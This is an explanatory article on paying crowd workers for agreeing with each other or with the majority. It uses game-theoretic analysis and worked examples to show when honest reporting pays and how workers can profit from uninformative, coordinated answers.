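# Paying crowd workers for agreeing with the majority, and how workers can game it

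## Why crowd workers are paid for agreeing with each other

Crowd work is paid work done online in very small pieces, such as tagging a photo or typing out a few seconds of audio. The person or firm that posts the tasks and pays the workers is called a requester. Requesters often have no practical way to check the answers they buy, so some use agreement pay, in which a worker's earnings on a task depend on how well their answer matches other workers' answers. Agreement pay is cheap and takes only a few lines of software to run. But it rewards workers for predicting each other's answers, which rewards accuracy only under certain conditions.

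Suppose a website wants to know whether a photo shows a weapon, so it pays three workers a few cents each to look. Two answer "yes" and one answers "no". The third worker may have been careless, or may have been the only one who zoomed in and saw that the gun was a toy. The website, called the requester, can't tell which, because it sees only the answers and not how carefully each worker looked. It also can't check them against the correct answer, or ground truth, because that is what it hired the workers to find.

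The website could have somebody check the answers, but crowd work pays so little per task that this rarely makes sense. *Operating an employer reputation system* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) reproduces some listings from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a task marketplace. One listing offered 136,725 tasks of finding pictures of estate agents, at 4 cents each, and most tasks on the site paid less than 50 cents. A checker who earns 15 dollars an hour and spends ten seconds on each answer costs about 4 cents an answer, as much as the answer itself. Sometimes the requester also lacks the knowledge to check. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) uses the example of deciding whether a picture of cells contains cancer cells, where a requester without a pathologist has nothing to compare the answers with. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* adds that the marketplace may not understand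 the task well enough to judge the answers either.

### Redundancy, gold questions and the appeal of agreement

Requesters usually deal with unreliable answers through redundancy, giving the same task to several workers and keeping the most common answer. If three workers each have an 80 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. With five workers, it is right about 94 percent of the time. But three workers cost three times as much as one, and redundancy alone gives workers no reason to be more careful, since those who click at random are still paid.

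Requesters can also mix in gold questions, tasks whose correct answers they already know. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*, a page of worked examples for Mechanical Turk requesters, describes a batch of 20 photos of which 5 are gold. Three workers each label the whole batch, and the software approves a worker's batch for payment if at least 4 of the 5 gold answers are right. The requester buys 60 judgements to label 15 new photos, or four judgements per new label. Somebody also has to work out the gold answers beforehand.

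Paying for agreement seems to avoid the extra cost. A requester who has bought three answers for redundancy can already score the three workers against each other. If two workers are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, on a yes-or-no question, they match in 68 cases out of 100. They are both right in 64 of those 68, so a matching answer is right 94 percent of the time, and a requester might reasonably treat a match as a stand-in for a check. But the 94 percent figure assumes that both workers looked at the photo and reported what they saw, which is the behaviour the payment is meant to produce.

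### The peer rule and the majority rule

Liu and Chen describe two rules for agreement pay on tasks with two possible answers. The requester gives a task to N randomly chosen workers and announces a base payment b and a bonus B. The workers answer independently, and Lᵢ denotes worker i's answer. Everyone who answers gets b, but the two rules differ in who also gets B.

**Peer rule.** For each worker i, the requester picks one other worker j at random from the group. Worker i earns

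b + B if Lᵢ = Lⱼ, and b otherwise.

Worker j's own bonus may depend on somebody else again.

**Majority rule.** The requester sets worker i's answer aside and finds the most common answer, M, among the remaining N − 1. Worker i earns

b + B if Lᵢ = M, and b otherwise.

If the remaining answers split evenly, both answers count as M and worker i gets the bonus either way. With an odd number of workers, this gives the same result as paying everyone in the majority. For example, with five workers, if the other four split two against two, worker i's own vote decides the majority, so worker i is always in it.

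Here is what a worker can expect to earn in a group of five, with b at 2 cents and B at 4 cents:

| Answers of the other four | Worker's answer | Peer rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 yes | yes | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| 4 yes | no | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| 3 yes, 1 no | yes | 5 cents | 6 cents |
| 3 yes, 1 no | no | 3 cents | 2 cents |
| 2 yes, 2 no | either | 4 cents | 6 cents |

Under the peer rule, a worker's chance of the bonus equals the share of the other workers who gave the same answer. A worker in the minority who matches one of the four others still has a one in four chance of the bonus, but the majority rule pays that worker only the base payment.

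Neither formula includes ground truth. Liu and Chen write the utility of a worker who makes an effort as b − c + B × P, where c is the cost of the effort and P is the chance of earning the bonus. A worker who makes no effort saves c and has a different P. The worker gets b either way, so any financial reason to study the photo must come from how studying it changes P.

### Penalties, rejections and lost work

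A requester can create the same incentive with a penalty. A worker who is promised 6 cents and loses 4 for a mismatch earns the same amounts as one who gets a base of 2 cents and a bonus of 4 for a match.

Rejection is harsher. On Mechanical Turk the requester approved or rejected each piece of work. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* explains that workers received no money before approval, which was automatic if the review period ran out. Silberman and Irani describe how a requester's software could automate the decision. It posts a photo-tagging task to two workers and pays both if their answers match. If they differ, it posts the task a third time, perhaps at a higher price and to a worker with some qualification. It then pays the two workers who agree, treats the odd answer out as wrong, and pays that worker nothing. In the notation above, b is zero and the whole fee depends on the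 match. The requester could still keep and use the rejected answer.

Rejection often hurt workers more by limiting their future work than by denying them the fee. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) examines two figures that Amazon tracked for each worker, the number of approved tasks and the percentage approved, both of which requesters could use as entry requirements. A worker with 98 approvals out of 100 falls to 97 percent with the next rejection, and can no longer take tasks that require 98 percent. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that workers worried a great deal about their approval rates and resented rejections that came automatically or without a reason. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) reviewed 437 worker comments and identified rejection as a major risk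 of the job. It threatened some workers' livelihoods. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls turning to the site in 2015, when an illness meant working from home, and relying on it as a full-time job. A worker who disagrees with the majority can therefore lose much more than a bonus of a few cents.

Workers objected specifically to this use of majorities. Turkopticon is a site that Silberman and Irani built so that workers could review requesters. The guidelines it hosts for academic requesters ask them not to reject work solely because it falls outside the majority, even if they rely on majority answers in their own analysis (Turkopticon, 2014). This request suggests that some requesters were rejecting work for that reason, but it doesn't show how many.

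### From a guessing game to a platform setting

The best-known early system built on agreement was the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish put online on 9 August 2003 and described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* in 2004. The game paired two strangers at random, showed them the same picture and let each type guesses that the other could not see. Once both had typed the same word, they earned points and moved on to the next picture. They had two and a half minutes and earned a large bonus for agreeing on 15 pictures. Players were told to think like each other, with no instruction to describe the picture. Since the picture was the only thing they had in common, the natural guess was a word for something in it.

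The word a pair agreed on became a label for the picture. It also became a "taboo" word, which later pairs could not use for that picture, so they had to find a more specific word than "man". A designer could require several pairs to agree on a word before it counted, but in the first version one pair was enough.

In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish then asked 15 people who had not played to judge the labels on 20 of the images. On average, the judges said they would use about 85 percent of an image's labels to describe it to someone who could not see it, and they considered fewer than 2 percent unrelated to the image.

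These results are good, but the setting favored the method. The 20 images came from those that already had more than five labels, so pairs had agreed on them repeatedly. The players played for fun, and their income didn't depend on the score. They could also type any word they liked, which makes a lucky match rare, whereas two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question match half the time. Even so, von Ahn and Dabbish worried that players might agree to type "a" for every image.

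In 2008 the same two researchers named this kind of reward "output agreement". Its basic form is the peer rule, but Liu and Chen extend the name to the majority rule.

Mechanical Turk offered requesters an option called SimplePlurality, which scored workers on agreement. It is described in Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, in a version dated September 2011 (a HIT, or "human intelligence task", was Amazon's name for a task). The software compared the workers' answers, looked for an agreed answer to each question, and calculated the percentage of questions on which each worker had given the agreed answer. A requester could set a score at which the software approved the work and a score below which it rejected it. If the requester set neither, the scores did not affect pay.

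Amazon's own example shows how crude this could be. Three workers answer four questions about a piece of clothing. On one question the second worker writes "sweater" where the others write "coat", and on another the third writes "green" where the others write "blue". All three agree on the size. On the last question they write "furry", "fur" and "furr", which the software treats as three different answers, so it leaves that question out of the scores. The first worker scores 100 percent and the other two score 66. If the requester had set the rejection line at 70, those two would have lost their pay over one disagreement each, even if their answers were correct.

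Requesters could also use the setting without affecting anyone's pay. In the batch of 20 photos described earlier, whether a worker gets paid depends on the gold questions, and SimplePlurality only measures how much the three workers agree on the other 15 photos.

Mechanical Turk once had another consensus option, in which the requester keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by a fixed margin. With a margin of two, voting might stop at 2–0, 3–1 or 4–2. *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) sets out to give this scheme a firmer theoretical basis. Practitioners complained that it had no theoretical guarantees and that a 7–2 consensus is not the same as a 6–1 consensus, although the margin is five in both.

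They were right, but for a narrower reason than it may seem. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and every voter is known to be right 70 percent of the time, votes of 7–2 and 6–1 both favour the leading answer by about 69 to 1, because each "yes" cancels one "no". In practice nobody knows the voters' accuracy, and two dissenters out of nine suggest a harder question or weaker workers than one out of seven does. Amazon eventually removed the option from its standard task designs.

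### Where requesters use consensus now

TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reported in August 2026 that Amazon would close the platform permanently on 30 September, but voting among workers continues elsewhere. The March 2026 revision of Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis's paper lists cases where organisations show the same item to several reviewers. Reviewers decide whether to escalate a transaction that looks like money laundering, whether to suspend an account that someone may have hijacked, or how to label test sets for machine learning. They may be crowd workers or experts, and increasingly they are language models. The paper notes that ordinary training data needs repeated labels less than it once did, since models can learn well from noisy ones.

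In these uses, the organisation relies on consensus to choose the label, judge how far to trust it, and decide when to stop buying votes. The calculations treat pay as a rate for a whole pool of workers, which depends on the pool's accuracy. One of the paper's case studies, for example, works out which of two pools of investigators in a real anti-money-laundering operation is more cost-effective. This is very different from docking an individual's pay for disagreeing. But Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis do not examine each labelling company, so it remains unclear how many still tie a worker's pay, or access to further tasks, to agreement.

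### Signals, priors and equilibria

Whether agreement pay works depends on what each worker expects the others to answer, and economists have a small vocabulary for this.

A **signal** is what a worker privately observes or concludes after looking at a task. The worker who zooms in on the photo and sees a toy has the signal "no weapon", while a colleague who only glances at it may have the signal "weapon". Signals can be wrong, and the requester sees only the answers that workers choose to send.

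The **prior** is the probability that an answer is correct before anyone looks at the photo. If 95 of every 100 photos on the website show no weapon, the prior for "no weapon" is 95 percent. A worker who has looked at a few hundred photos will have a fair idea of this number and can use it to guess the next answer without opening the photo.

A set of strategies is an **equilibrium** if no worker can gain by changing only their own strategy, given what they know. Suppose the three workers are paid under the majority rule and all answer "no" to every photo. If one of them sees an obvious gun, answering "yes" would forfeit the bonus, because the other two will still answer "no", so that worker answers "no" as well. In this uninformative equilibrium, the answers do not depend on the workers' signals, so the requester learns nothing from them.

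In a truthful equilibrium, every worker reports their signal honestly, and nobody gains by doing otherwise. Economists use the term "peer prediction" for payment rules designed to create such an equilibrium using other workers' reports, and Liu and Chen consider output agreement the simplest of these rules. Under the majority rule, the worker who has just seen a gun expects to earn more by answering honestly only if the other two are more likely to answer "yes" than "no".

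## When the honest answer earns the most

Take a worker under the peer rule who has looked at a photo and expects the randomly chosen peer to answer honestly. Write Pr(yes | yes) for the probability that the peer's signal is "yes" when the worker's own signal is "yes". With base payment b and bonus B, answering "yes" earns b + B × Pr(yes | yes) on average, and answering "no" earns b + B × Pr(no | yes). These two probabilities add up to one, so the honest answer pays better exactly when

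Pr(yes | yes) > 1/2.

Likewise, a worker whose signal is "no" maximizes expected pay by saying so when Pr(no | no) > 1/2. If both inequalities hold for every worker, honesty is an equilibrium. Neither b nor B appears in them, so a requester can't make them hold by raising the bonus. A bigger bonus only increases the expected advantage of whichever answer already pays more.

In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) call beliefs that meet this condition "self-dominating" and prove the result for any number of possible answers. When there are more than two, the worker only has to believe that their own answer is the peer's most likely one. In their example with answers x, y and z, a worker who observes z believes the peer has a 50 percent chance of observing z, 30 percent for y and 20 percent for x, so z pays best. Workers can start from different priors and draw different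 conclusions from what they see, as long as each meets the condition. Faltings and colleagues consider the condition realistic when everybody observes the same thing, such as the number of customers in a restaurant at a given moment.

Many workers care about more than their average pay, because a low approval rate can shut them out of future tasks. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) shows that when the condition holds, honest answers also give a worker the best chance of reaching any particular score over a batch of similar, independent tasks.

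### How accurate workers have to be

The condition becomes easier to judge when it is written in terms of the prior and the workers' accuracy. Let p be the prior for "yes", and suppose that every worker is right with probability q, whichever answer is correct, with q above one half and independent mistakes. After a "yes" signal, the probability that "yes" is correct is

π = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

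An honest peer says "yes" with probability πq + (1 − π)(1 − q), which is above one half exactly when π is. That requires p > 1 − q. The same steps for a "no" signal give 1 − p > 1 − q. Both conditions hold only if q is larger than the prior of the more common answer, so workers have to be more accurate than somebody who always gives that answer without looking. Accuracy of 61 percent is enough if 60 percent of photos show no weapon, but 94 percent is too low if 95 percent show no weapon.

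Under the majority rule, if a large group of workers answer honestly and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is almost certainly correct. A worker's chance of the bonus is then close to the chance that their answer is correct, so answering honestly earns the most when, whichever signal a worker sees, the answer it indicates is more likely true than false. If accuracy is the same for both answers, this again means that the accuracy q must exceed the prior of the more common answer.

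The two rules can reward different answers when one kind of mistake is more frequent than the other. Suppose that 10 percent of items are defective, and that workers notice 55 percent of real defects and wrongly report one in 2 percent of sound items. A worker who sees a defect can be 75 percent sure that it is real, but a peer would report it with a probability of only 42 percent, so under the peer rule the worker earns more by answering "no defect". In a large enough group, the 55 percent who notice a real defect form a majority, so the majority rule pays a worker who honestly reports a defect about 75 percent of the time. In a small group, the workers who notice a real defect are often a minority by chance, and this advantage can disappear.

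### A rare defect

Now suppose that workers are equally good at both kinds of item. Defects occur in 10 percent of items, and workers are right 80 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 items, 100 are defective and 900 are sound. An honest worker who inspects them all reports 80 of the real defects, and also reports defects in 180 of the sound items. Only 80 of those 260 reports are correct, so a worker who sees a defect should put the chance that it is real at about 31 percent. The probability that an honest peer also reports one is

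0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2 = 0.385.

With a base payment of 2 cents and a bonus of 4, a worker who sees a defect earns about 3.5 cents on average by saying "defect" under the peer rule and about 4.5 by saying "no defect." Under the majority rule with a large group, the figures are 3.2 and 4.8 cents. A worker who sees no defect can expect an honest peer to agree 78 percent of the time. Workers therefore earn the most on average by saying "no defect," whether or not they see one. Faltings and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer is unhappy with a product that has an excellent reputation. The customer may decide they got a bad sample and still expect most other customers to be satisfied.

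If the instructions ask for the answer most likely to be correct, this worker is being sincere when they say "no defect". Even when they think they have seen a defect, "no defect" is right 69 percent of the time, so it is still their best guess. Over the 1,000 items, a worker who always says "no defect" makes 100 mistakes, compared with 200 for one who reports every signal.

The requester wants to combine the answers, and the workers' signals are much more useful for that than their best guesses. If nine workers report their signals honestly, the majority detects a real defect about 98 percent of the time and wrongly flags about 2 percent of the sound items, which comes to around 20 mistakes in 1,000 items. If all nine give the answer that pays best, they answer "no defect" every time and miss all 100 defects. Each worker is sensible to let a strong prior outweigh one weak signal, but the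 combined answers then count the prior nine times, when the requester could have weighed it once against all nine signals together.

The result also looks excellent from the outside, because the workers agree on every item and software that measures agreement gives them all a perfect score. The incentive to stop reporting defects grows as more workers stop, because a worker who still reports them can't match a peer who doesn't.

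Seeing a defect raises the worker's estimate of the chance that a peer will report one from 26 to 38 percent. Under plain agreement pay, the worker still expects to earn more by reporting no defect, because 38 percent is less than half. A payment that gives more for matching on a rare answer can make the honest report earn more.

### Experts who know that most people are wrong

The inspector in that example had good reason to doubt what they saw, but an expert who has no doubt may face the same incentive. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the correct answer is Maine. Someone who knows this probably also knows that most others will say Florida. If one worker in ten knows the answer and the rest say Florida, a worker who answers "Maine" wins the bonus about 10 percent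 of the time under the peer rule and almost never under the majority rule.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) studies questions of this kind. In one of their examples, reported in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, most people wrongly say that the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, rather than Harrisburg, because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city in the state. Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, since those who are wrong are often as confident as those who are right.

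Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, give an example closer to paid work. A requester asks workers to translate a foreign word that sounds like a word in their own language. Most workers assume the two words mean the same thing. Bilingual workers know they don't, but may give the false translation anyway so that the requester keeps hiring them.

With the rare defect, honesty becomes an equilibrium again once inspectors are right more than 90 percent of the time. More skill would not help the geography expert, who is already certain. The expert's honest answer starts to pay only when enough of the other workers learn it too.

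The requester's loss also differs between the two examples. With the rare defect, honest reports would have produced a correct majority, and the payment keeps the requester from getting it. With Florida and Maine, the majority is wrong even if everybody is honest, so a requester who keeps the most common answer gets "Florida" either way. In that case the payment removes the dissenting answers. One "Maine" in ten might have made somebody look at a map. Smarter ways of combining answers also depend on dissent. Prelec and colleagues, for example, choose the answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted, which can work only if the few who know the answer are willing to give it.

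### What the workers know in common

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) give a general account of what agreement pay collects if it doesn't reliably collect what each worker knows. They start from the ESP game, where a player who recognises a woodcock will often type "bird" because the partner may not know what a woodcock is.

In the model, the world is in one of several possible states, and each player can tell some of these states apart but not others. One player may be able to tell a woodcock from a pigeon, while the other sees only that both are birds. Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. In the example, it is common knowledge that the animal is a bird, but not that it is a woodcock.

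Waggoner and Chen prove that for any question, and whatever two workers know, paying them for agreement has an equilibrium in which both give the best answer that their common knowledge supports. Both use the same information, so they always reach the same answer, and a worker who gives a different one won't match the other. The result also covers payments that shrink gradually as two answers move apart. For example, two workers might each transcribe thirty seconds of speech and earn less for every edit needed to turn one transcript into the other.

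This is a modest guarantee. "Bird" is a true and useful label, but if the workers have little in common beyond the prior, the same equilibrium gives the requester only the prior. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, not that workers will reach it, and the same game also has uninformative equilibria.

Waggoner and Chen show that even a cleverer payment rule can't guarantee that honesty earns the most without some assumption about what the workers know. If one worker knows the correct answer and the others know nothing about it, the others' reports can't vary with the truth. For each report the informed worker might make, the expected payment is therefore the same whichever answer is correct. If "yes" pays best when the correct answer is "yes", it also pays best when the correct answer is "no". So no payment based on the reports alone can make this worker strictly prefer "yes"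 in one case and "no" in the other. A flat fee would give the worker no reason either to lie or to be honest.

Faltings and colleagues reach a related conclusion for payments that use only the workers' answers, and the inspection example illustrates it. One worker believes that 10 percent of items are defective and sees a defect. Another believes that 64 percent are defective and sees none. With 80 percent accuracy, both now put the chance of a defect at 31 percent, and both expect an honest peer to report one with probability 0.385. Under any payment of this kind, each answer has the same expected payment for both workers, so the same answer is best for both, even though their honest answers would differ.

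Della Penna and Reid approach the problem from the requester's side. Suppose a payment rule rewards well-informed, honest workers, as it should. If another group reports a shared prejudice and their answers happen to form the same pattern, the rule must reward them too, because payment depends only on the answers.

These results limit what a requester can guarantee, but some honest equilibria may still be reachable. A requester who can safely assume something about the workers, such as the condition at the start of this section, can elicit more than common knowledge. However, the requester has to know that the assumption holds, usually without the correct answers to test it on.

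### Guessing what the others will guess

Knowing that a good equilibrium exists doesn't tell us how two workers would reach it. A natural way is for one worker to assume the other answers honestly, work out the best reply, then work out the other worker's best reply to that, and continue until the replies stop changing. Waggoner and Chen give a small example showing that this process can go badly wrong.

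Two players each choose answer A or B, and the correct answer depends on which of three states the world is in. Both players know the probability of each state. A is correct in state 1, which has a probability of 0.40. B is correct in states 2 and 3, which have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, so B is correct 60 percent of the time. Player 1 can tell state 1 from the other two, so they always know the correct answer. Player 2 can recognise state 3 but can't tell state 1 from state 2. The players earn a fixed reward if their answers match and nothing otherwise.

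| State | Probability | Correct answer | Player 1, honest | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's next reply | Player 2's next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | 0.35 | B | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | 0.25 | B | B | B | A | A |

Suppose player 1 starts with the honest answers. When player 2 can't tell whether the state is 1 or 2, state 1 is slightly more likely, at 0.40 out of 0.75, or 53 percent. Player 2 therefore says A in both of these states and B only in state 3. These are also player 2's honest answers.

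If the state is 2 or 3, player 1 knows that B is correct. But state 2 is the more likely of the two, at 58 percent, and in state 2 player 2 now says A. So player 1 does better by saying A too, which means saying A in every state. Player 2's best reply is to do the same, and neither can gain by changing.

Both players now always say A, the answer that is less likely to be correct. They do so even in state 3, where each of them knows that the answer is B, because player 1 can't be sure that player 2 knows. The incentive is strong because honest players would match only in states 1 and 3, or 65 percent of the time, whereas players who always say A match every time. Always saying B would pay just as well and be right more often, and their common knowledge supports it, but this chain of reasoning leads them to A. Waggoner and Chen show that the example can be made so extreme that the players settle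 on an answer that is almost never correct.

The results are better when each player's best reply is an average. Suppose two players count the cells in a microscope image, and the count is 100 in state 1 and 200 in states 2 and 3. The requester reduces their pay in proportion to the squared difference between their reports, so each player's best reply is the average of what they expect the other to report. Player 1 starts by reporting 100 or 200, depending on the state. Player 2 replies with 147 in states 1 and 2, and with 200 in state 3. Player 1's next reply is 147 or 169, and player 2's is 157 or 169. The reports converge on 160, the average count over the three states.

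Waggoner and Chen prove that whenever the question asks for a mean and the payment takes this form, the players converge on the mean according to their common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen find this encouraging, since many practical tasks ask for a number. But in the example both players finish by reporting 160 for every image, even though player 1 can see the exact count, so the requester gets an unbiased number but learns nothing about the particular image.

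John Maynard Keynes described the same kind of reasoning in *The General Theory* in 1936. He compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and tries to work out what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Experts face this problem too. *Price Variations in a Stock Market With Many Agents* points out that traders who already know the next dividend still don't know how the less rational traders will behave. The person who knows about Maine is in much the same position, because they know the right answer but not how the other workers will respond.

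People often coordinate without going through all these steps. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such an answer is now called a focal point, a choice that stands out to everyone and that everyone expects to stand out to the others. It doesn't have to be the best choice, and noon is no more correct than other times.

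In crowd work, the honest answer is plausibly the focal one, since it is what the task asks for. The ESP game similarly relied on the picture as the focal point. But Waggoner and Chen point out that when honesty isn't an equilibrium, a worker who first thinks of the honest answer has a reason to keep thinking. Their example, however, requires each player to know the exact probabilities and what the other can see. Crowd workers who spend ten seconds on a photo may never think past the honest answer.

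### Evidence that comes in degrees

The analysis so far has assumed that a worker's signal is one of the answers on the form. In practice, a worker who grades an essay forms a more detailed impression but can only report "high" or "low". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show that this difference can stop honest reporting from being an equilibrium.

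In the main example, each worker's signal is a number made up of two parts, one shared by everybody who reads the essay and the other the worker's own random error. Both parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The requester announces a threshold, and workers are supposed to answer "high" if their signal is above it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a worker's signal is 0.11. Half of the variation in signals is random error, so this worker should expect a peer's signal to be around 0.055, which is below the threshold. The chance that the peer says "high" is about 48.5 percent, so "low" is the better-paid answer even though "high" is the honest one. The usual test misses this because it averages over all workers on each side of the threshold, including those far from it. On average, a worker with a signal above the threshold has a 64 percent chance that a peer's signal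 is also above it, and a worker with a signal below the threshold has a 69 percent chance that a peer's signal is also below it. Both figures are more than half, so the payment scheme passes the test.

The same is true for every signal between 0.1 and 0.2. If all the workers in that range switch to "low", the threshold they actually use becomes 0.2, and then workers with signals up to 0.4 have a reason to switch. Frongillo and colleagues study a slower version, in which only a small share of workers adjusts at any time. The threshold still drifts upwards until everybody says "low" for every essay. If the requester announces a threshold below zero, it drifts down until everybody says "high". A threshold of exactly zero, with half of the essays on each side, is an equilibrium, but any error in setting it starts the drift.

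The outcome is better when signals fall into two well-separated clusters, such as essays that are clearly good or clearly bad. Few workers then have a signal near the threshold between the clusters, and that threshold can be stable. A lopsided distribution without two such clusters doesn't help. These results come from mathematics and numerical examples, not data on real workers, and they depend on workers noticing how others answer and adjusting. Workers who get little feedback would have less to adjust to, although their bonuses reveal something about how others answer.

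One way to avoid the threshold is to ask workers to rank items instead of judging each one separately. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reviewer who expects the others to call nearly every submission acceptable, and so has a reason to call a weak one acceptable too. Under their method, reviewers rank the submissions, and each reviewer gains a point for every pair that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for every pair that the peer reverses.

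Even if most submissions are acceptable, a reviewer who knows nothing about two of them has no reason to think either is better. This 50 percent prior gives ranking its advantage, because any accuracy above 50 percent satisfies the condition. Chen and colleagues prove that an honest ranking then gives a reviewer the best chance of reaching any given score, provided that the others are honest too. The result holds even if some reviewers are much less accurate than others. Their experiments use simulated rankings and an existing set of sushi preferences, so they don't show how paid reviewers would respond.

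The proof assumes that reviewers have no reason to favour one item over another before looking, and that each reviewer is more likely to put a pair in the right order than the wrong one. A common misconception breaks the second assumption. Asked to rank Maine and Florida by their distance from Africa, most people would still wrongly put Florida first, and the expert would still earn more by agreeing with them. A ranking also doesn't show how many items are good enough, so a requester who needs a yes or no for each one still has to choose a cutoff.

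## How workers can agree without doing the work

So far, we have assumed that workers get their signals without effort. In practice, they have to open the photo, zoom in and think, which takes time they could spend on another task. They can also skip this and click "yes". Agreement pay has to make looking at the photo worth the effort, and sometimes no bonus is large enough to do that.

### How large the bonus has to be

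Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, that looking at a photo costs a worker c cents' worth of effort, and that a worker who looks is right with probability q. Two workers who both look and answer honestly match when they are both right or both wrong, which has a probability of q² + (1 − q)². A worker who doesn't look matches an honest peer half the time, whatever they answer, because the peer says "yes" to half of the photos. Under the peer rule, looking is therefore worthwhile when

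B × (q² + (1 − q)² − 1/2) ≥ c.

With 90 percent accuracy, honest workers match 82 percent of the time, 32 points more often than a guesser does. If looking at the task costs a worker 2 cents, the bonus for matching has to be at least 2 / 0.32 = 6.25 cents. Liu and Chen derive a more general minimum that allows for careless workers being right more than half the time.

The minimum bonus rises steeply as accuracy falls, because both the worker's mistakes and the peer's prevent matches. The table's last column shows the bonus that would be enough if the requester knew the correct answers and paid only for those.

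| Accuracy | Smallest bonus, peer rule | Smallest bonus, known answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.25 cents | 5 cents |
| 80% | 11.1 cents | 6.7 cents |
| 70% | 25 cents | 10 cents |
| 60% | 100 cents | 20 cents |

Under the majority rule, the minimum bonus is closer to the last column because a group of honest workers makes fewer mistakes than one peer. With five workers who are each 90 percent accurate, the minimum is about 5.3 cents. Liu and Chen prove that in a large enough group, the majority rule needs a smaller bonus than the peer rule and costs the requester less in total.

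These minimums assume that the other workers look at the photos. If everyone always says "yes", their answers match every time. The next table shows what each of two 90 percent accurate workers earns per photo under the peer rule, minus the cost of effort and excluding the base payment.

| What both workers do | Bonus of 6.25 cents | Bonus of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Look and answer honestly | 3.1 cents | 6.2 cents |
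| Guess at random | 3.1 cents | 5 cents |
| Always say "yes" | 6.25 cents | 10 cents |

The larger bonus makes honest work pay better than guessing, but it also increases the advantage of always saying "yes" from 3.1 cents to 3.8. Workers get this advantage only if they settle on the same answer, so lazy workers who guess independently gain nothing from it.

### When one answer is usually right

Now let "yes" be correct for 90 percent of the photos, and keep accuracy at 90 percent. An honest peer says "yes" to nine tenths of the photos where that is correct and, by mistake, to one tenth of the others, so the peer's overall share of "yes" answers is

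0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A worker who always says "yes" matches this peer 82 percent of the time, exactly as often as a worker who looks. Looking costs 2 cents and doesn't raise the expected bonus, so no bonus, however large, gives workers a reason to look. The majority rule doesn't help either. In a large honest group the majority is almost always right, and "yes" is the right answer for 90 percent of the photos, so a worker who always says "yes" matches the majority about 90 percent of the time.

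If p is the prior for the more common answer, the condition becomes

B × (2q − 1) × (q − p) ≥ c.

For workers who are 90 percent accurate, the smallest bonus that makes looking worthwhile is 12.5 cents when p is 70 percent, 25 cents when it is 80 percent, and 50 cents when it is 85 percent. At 90 percent, no bonus is large enough. This is the same limit that decided whether honesty was an equilibrium for workers who had already looked, but the required bonus becomes large well before p reaches it. At 85 percent, a worker who has looked still does best by answering honestly, but the requester has to offer a 50-cent bonus to get 2 cents' worth of looking.

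### Every payment rule has an equilibrium without information

Waggoner and Chen show that if payment depends only on what workers report, it is practically impossible to design a rule under which blind answers are never an equilibrium. The blind strategies they consider include tossing a coin and always giving the same answer.

We can check whether a payment rule has an equilibrium in such strategies by removing the photo and the signals. This leaves a simpler game in which each worker picks a report and a table lists the payments for every combination of reports. Waggoner and Chen proved that the original game has an uninformative equilibrium if and only if this simpler game has an equilibrium.

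To prove this, suppose that the workers play an equilibrium of the simpler game and ignore their photos. A worker who does look at the photo learns nothing about what the others will report, because their reports don't depend on it. The best report is therefore the same with or without the photo, so nobody gains by using their signal. The converse also holds, because workers who ignore their signals are in effect playing the simpler game.

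John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, so the theorem covers practically any form with a fixed list of answers. Under the peer rule for two workers, the simpler game has three equilibria: both workers always say "yes", both always say "no", or both toss a coin. These equilibria are stronger when looking takes effort, because a worker who looks then spends that effort on useless information.

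The theorem does not apply to gold questions, because they make the payment depend on the correct answer, and a worker can learn something about that answer by looking at the photo.

### Why blind agreement can pay more than honesty

The theorem does not specify how much an uninformative equilibrium pays. When workers are paid simply for agreeing, they earn the most by all giving the same fixed answer, because they then get the bonus every time.

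More elaborate payments can have the same flaw. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) gives an example of a payment for product feedback that makes honest reporting an equilibrium. But each reviewer would expect to earn more if they all always reported a bad experience ($2.62) or all always reported a good one ($1.54). Jurca and Faltings had already shown that every payment rule they considered for two possible reports has a dishonest equilibrium that pays more than the honest one.

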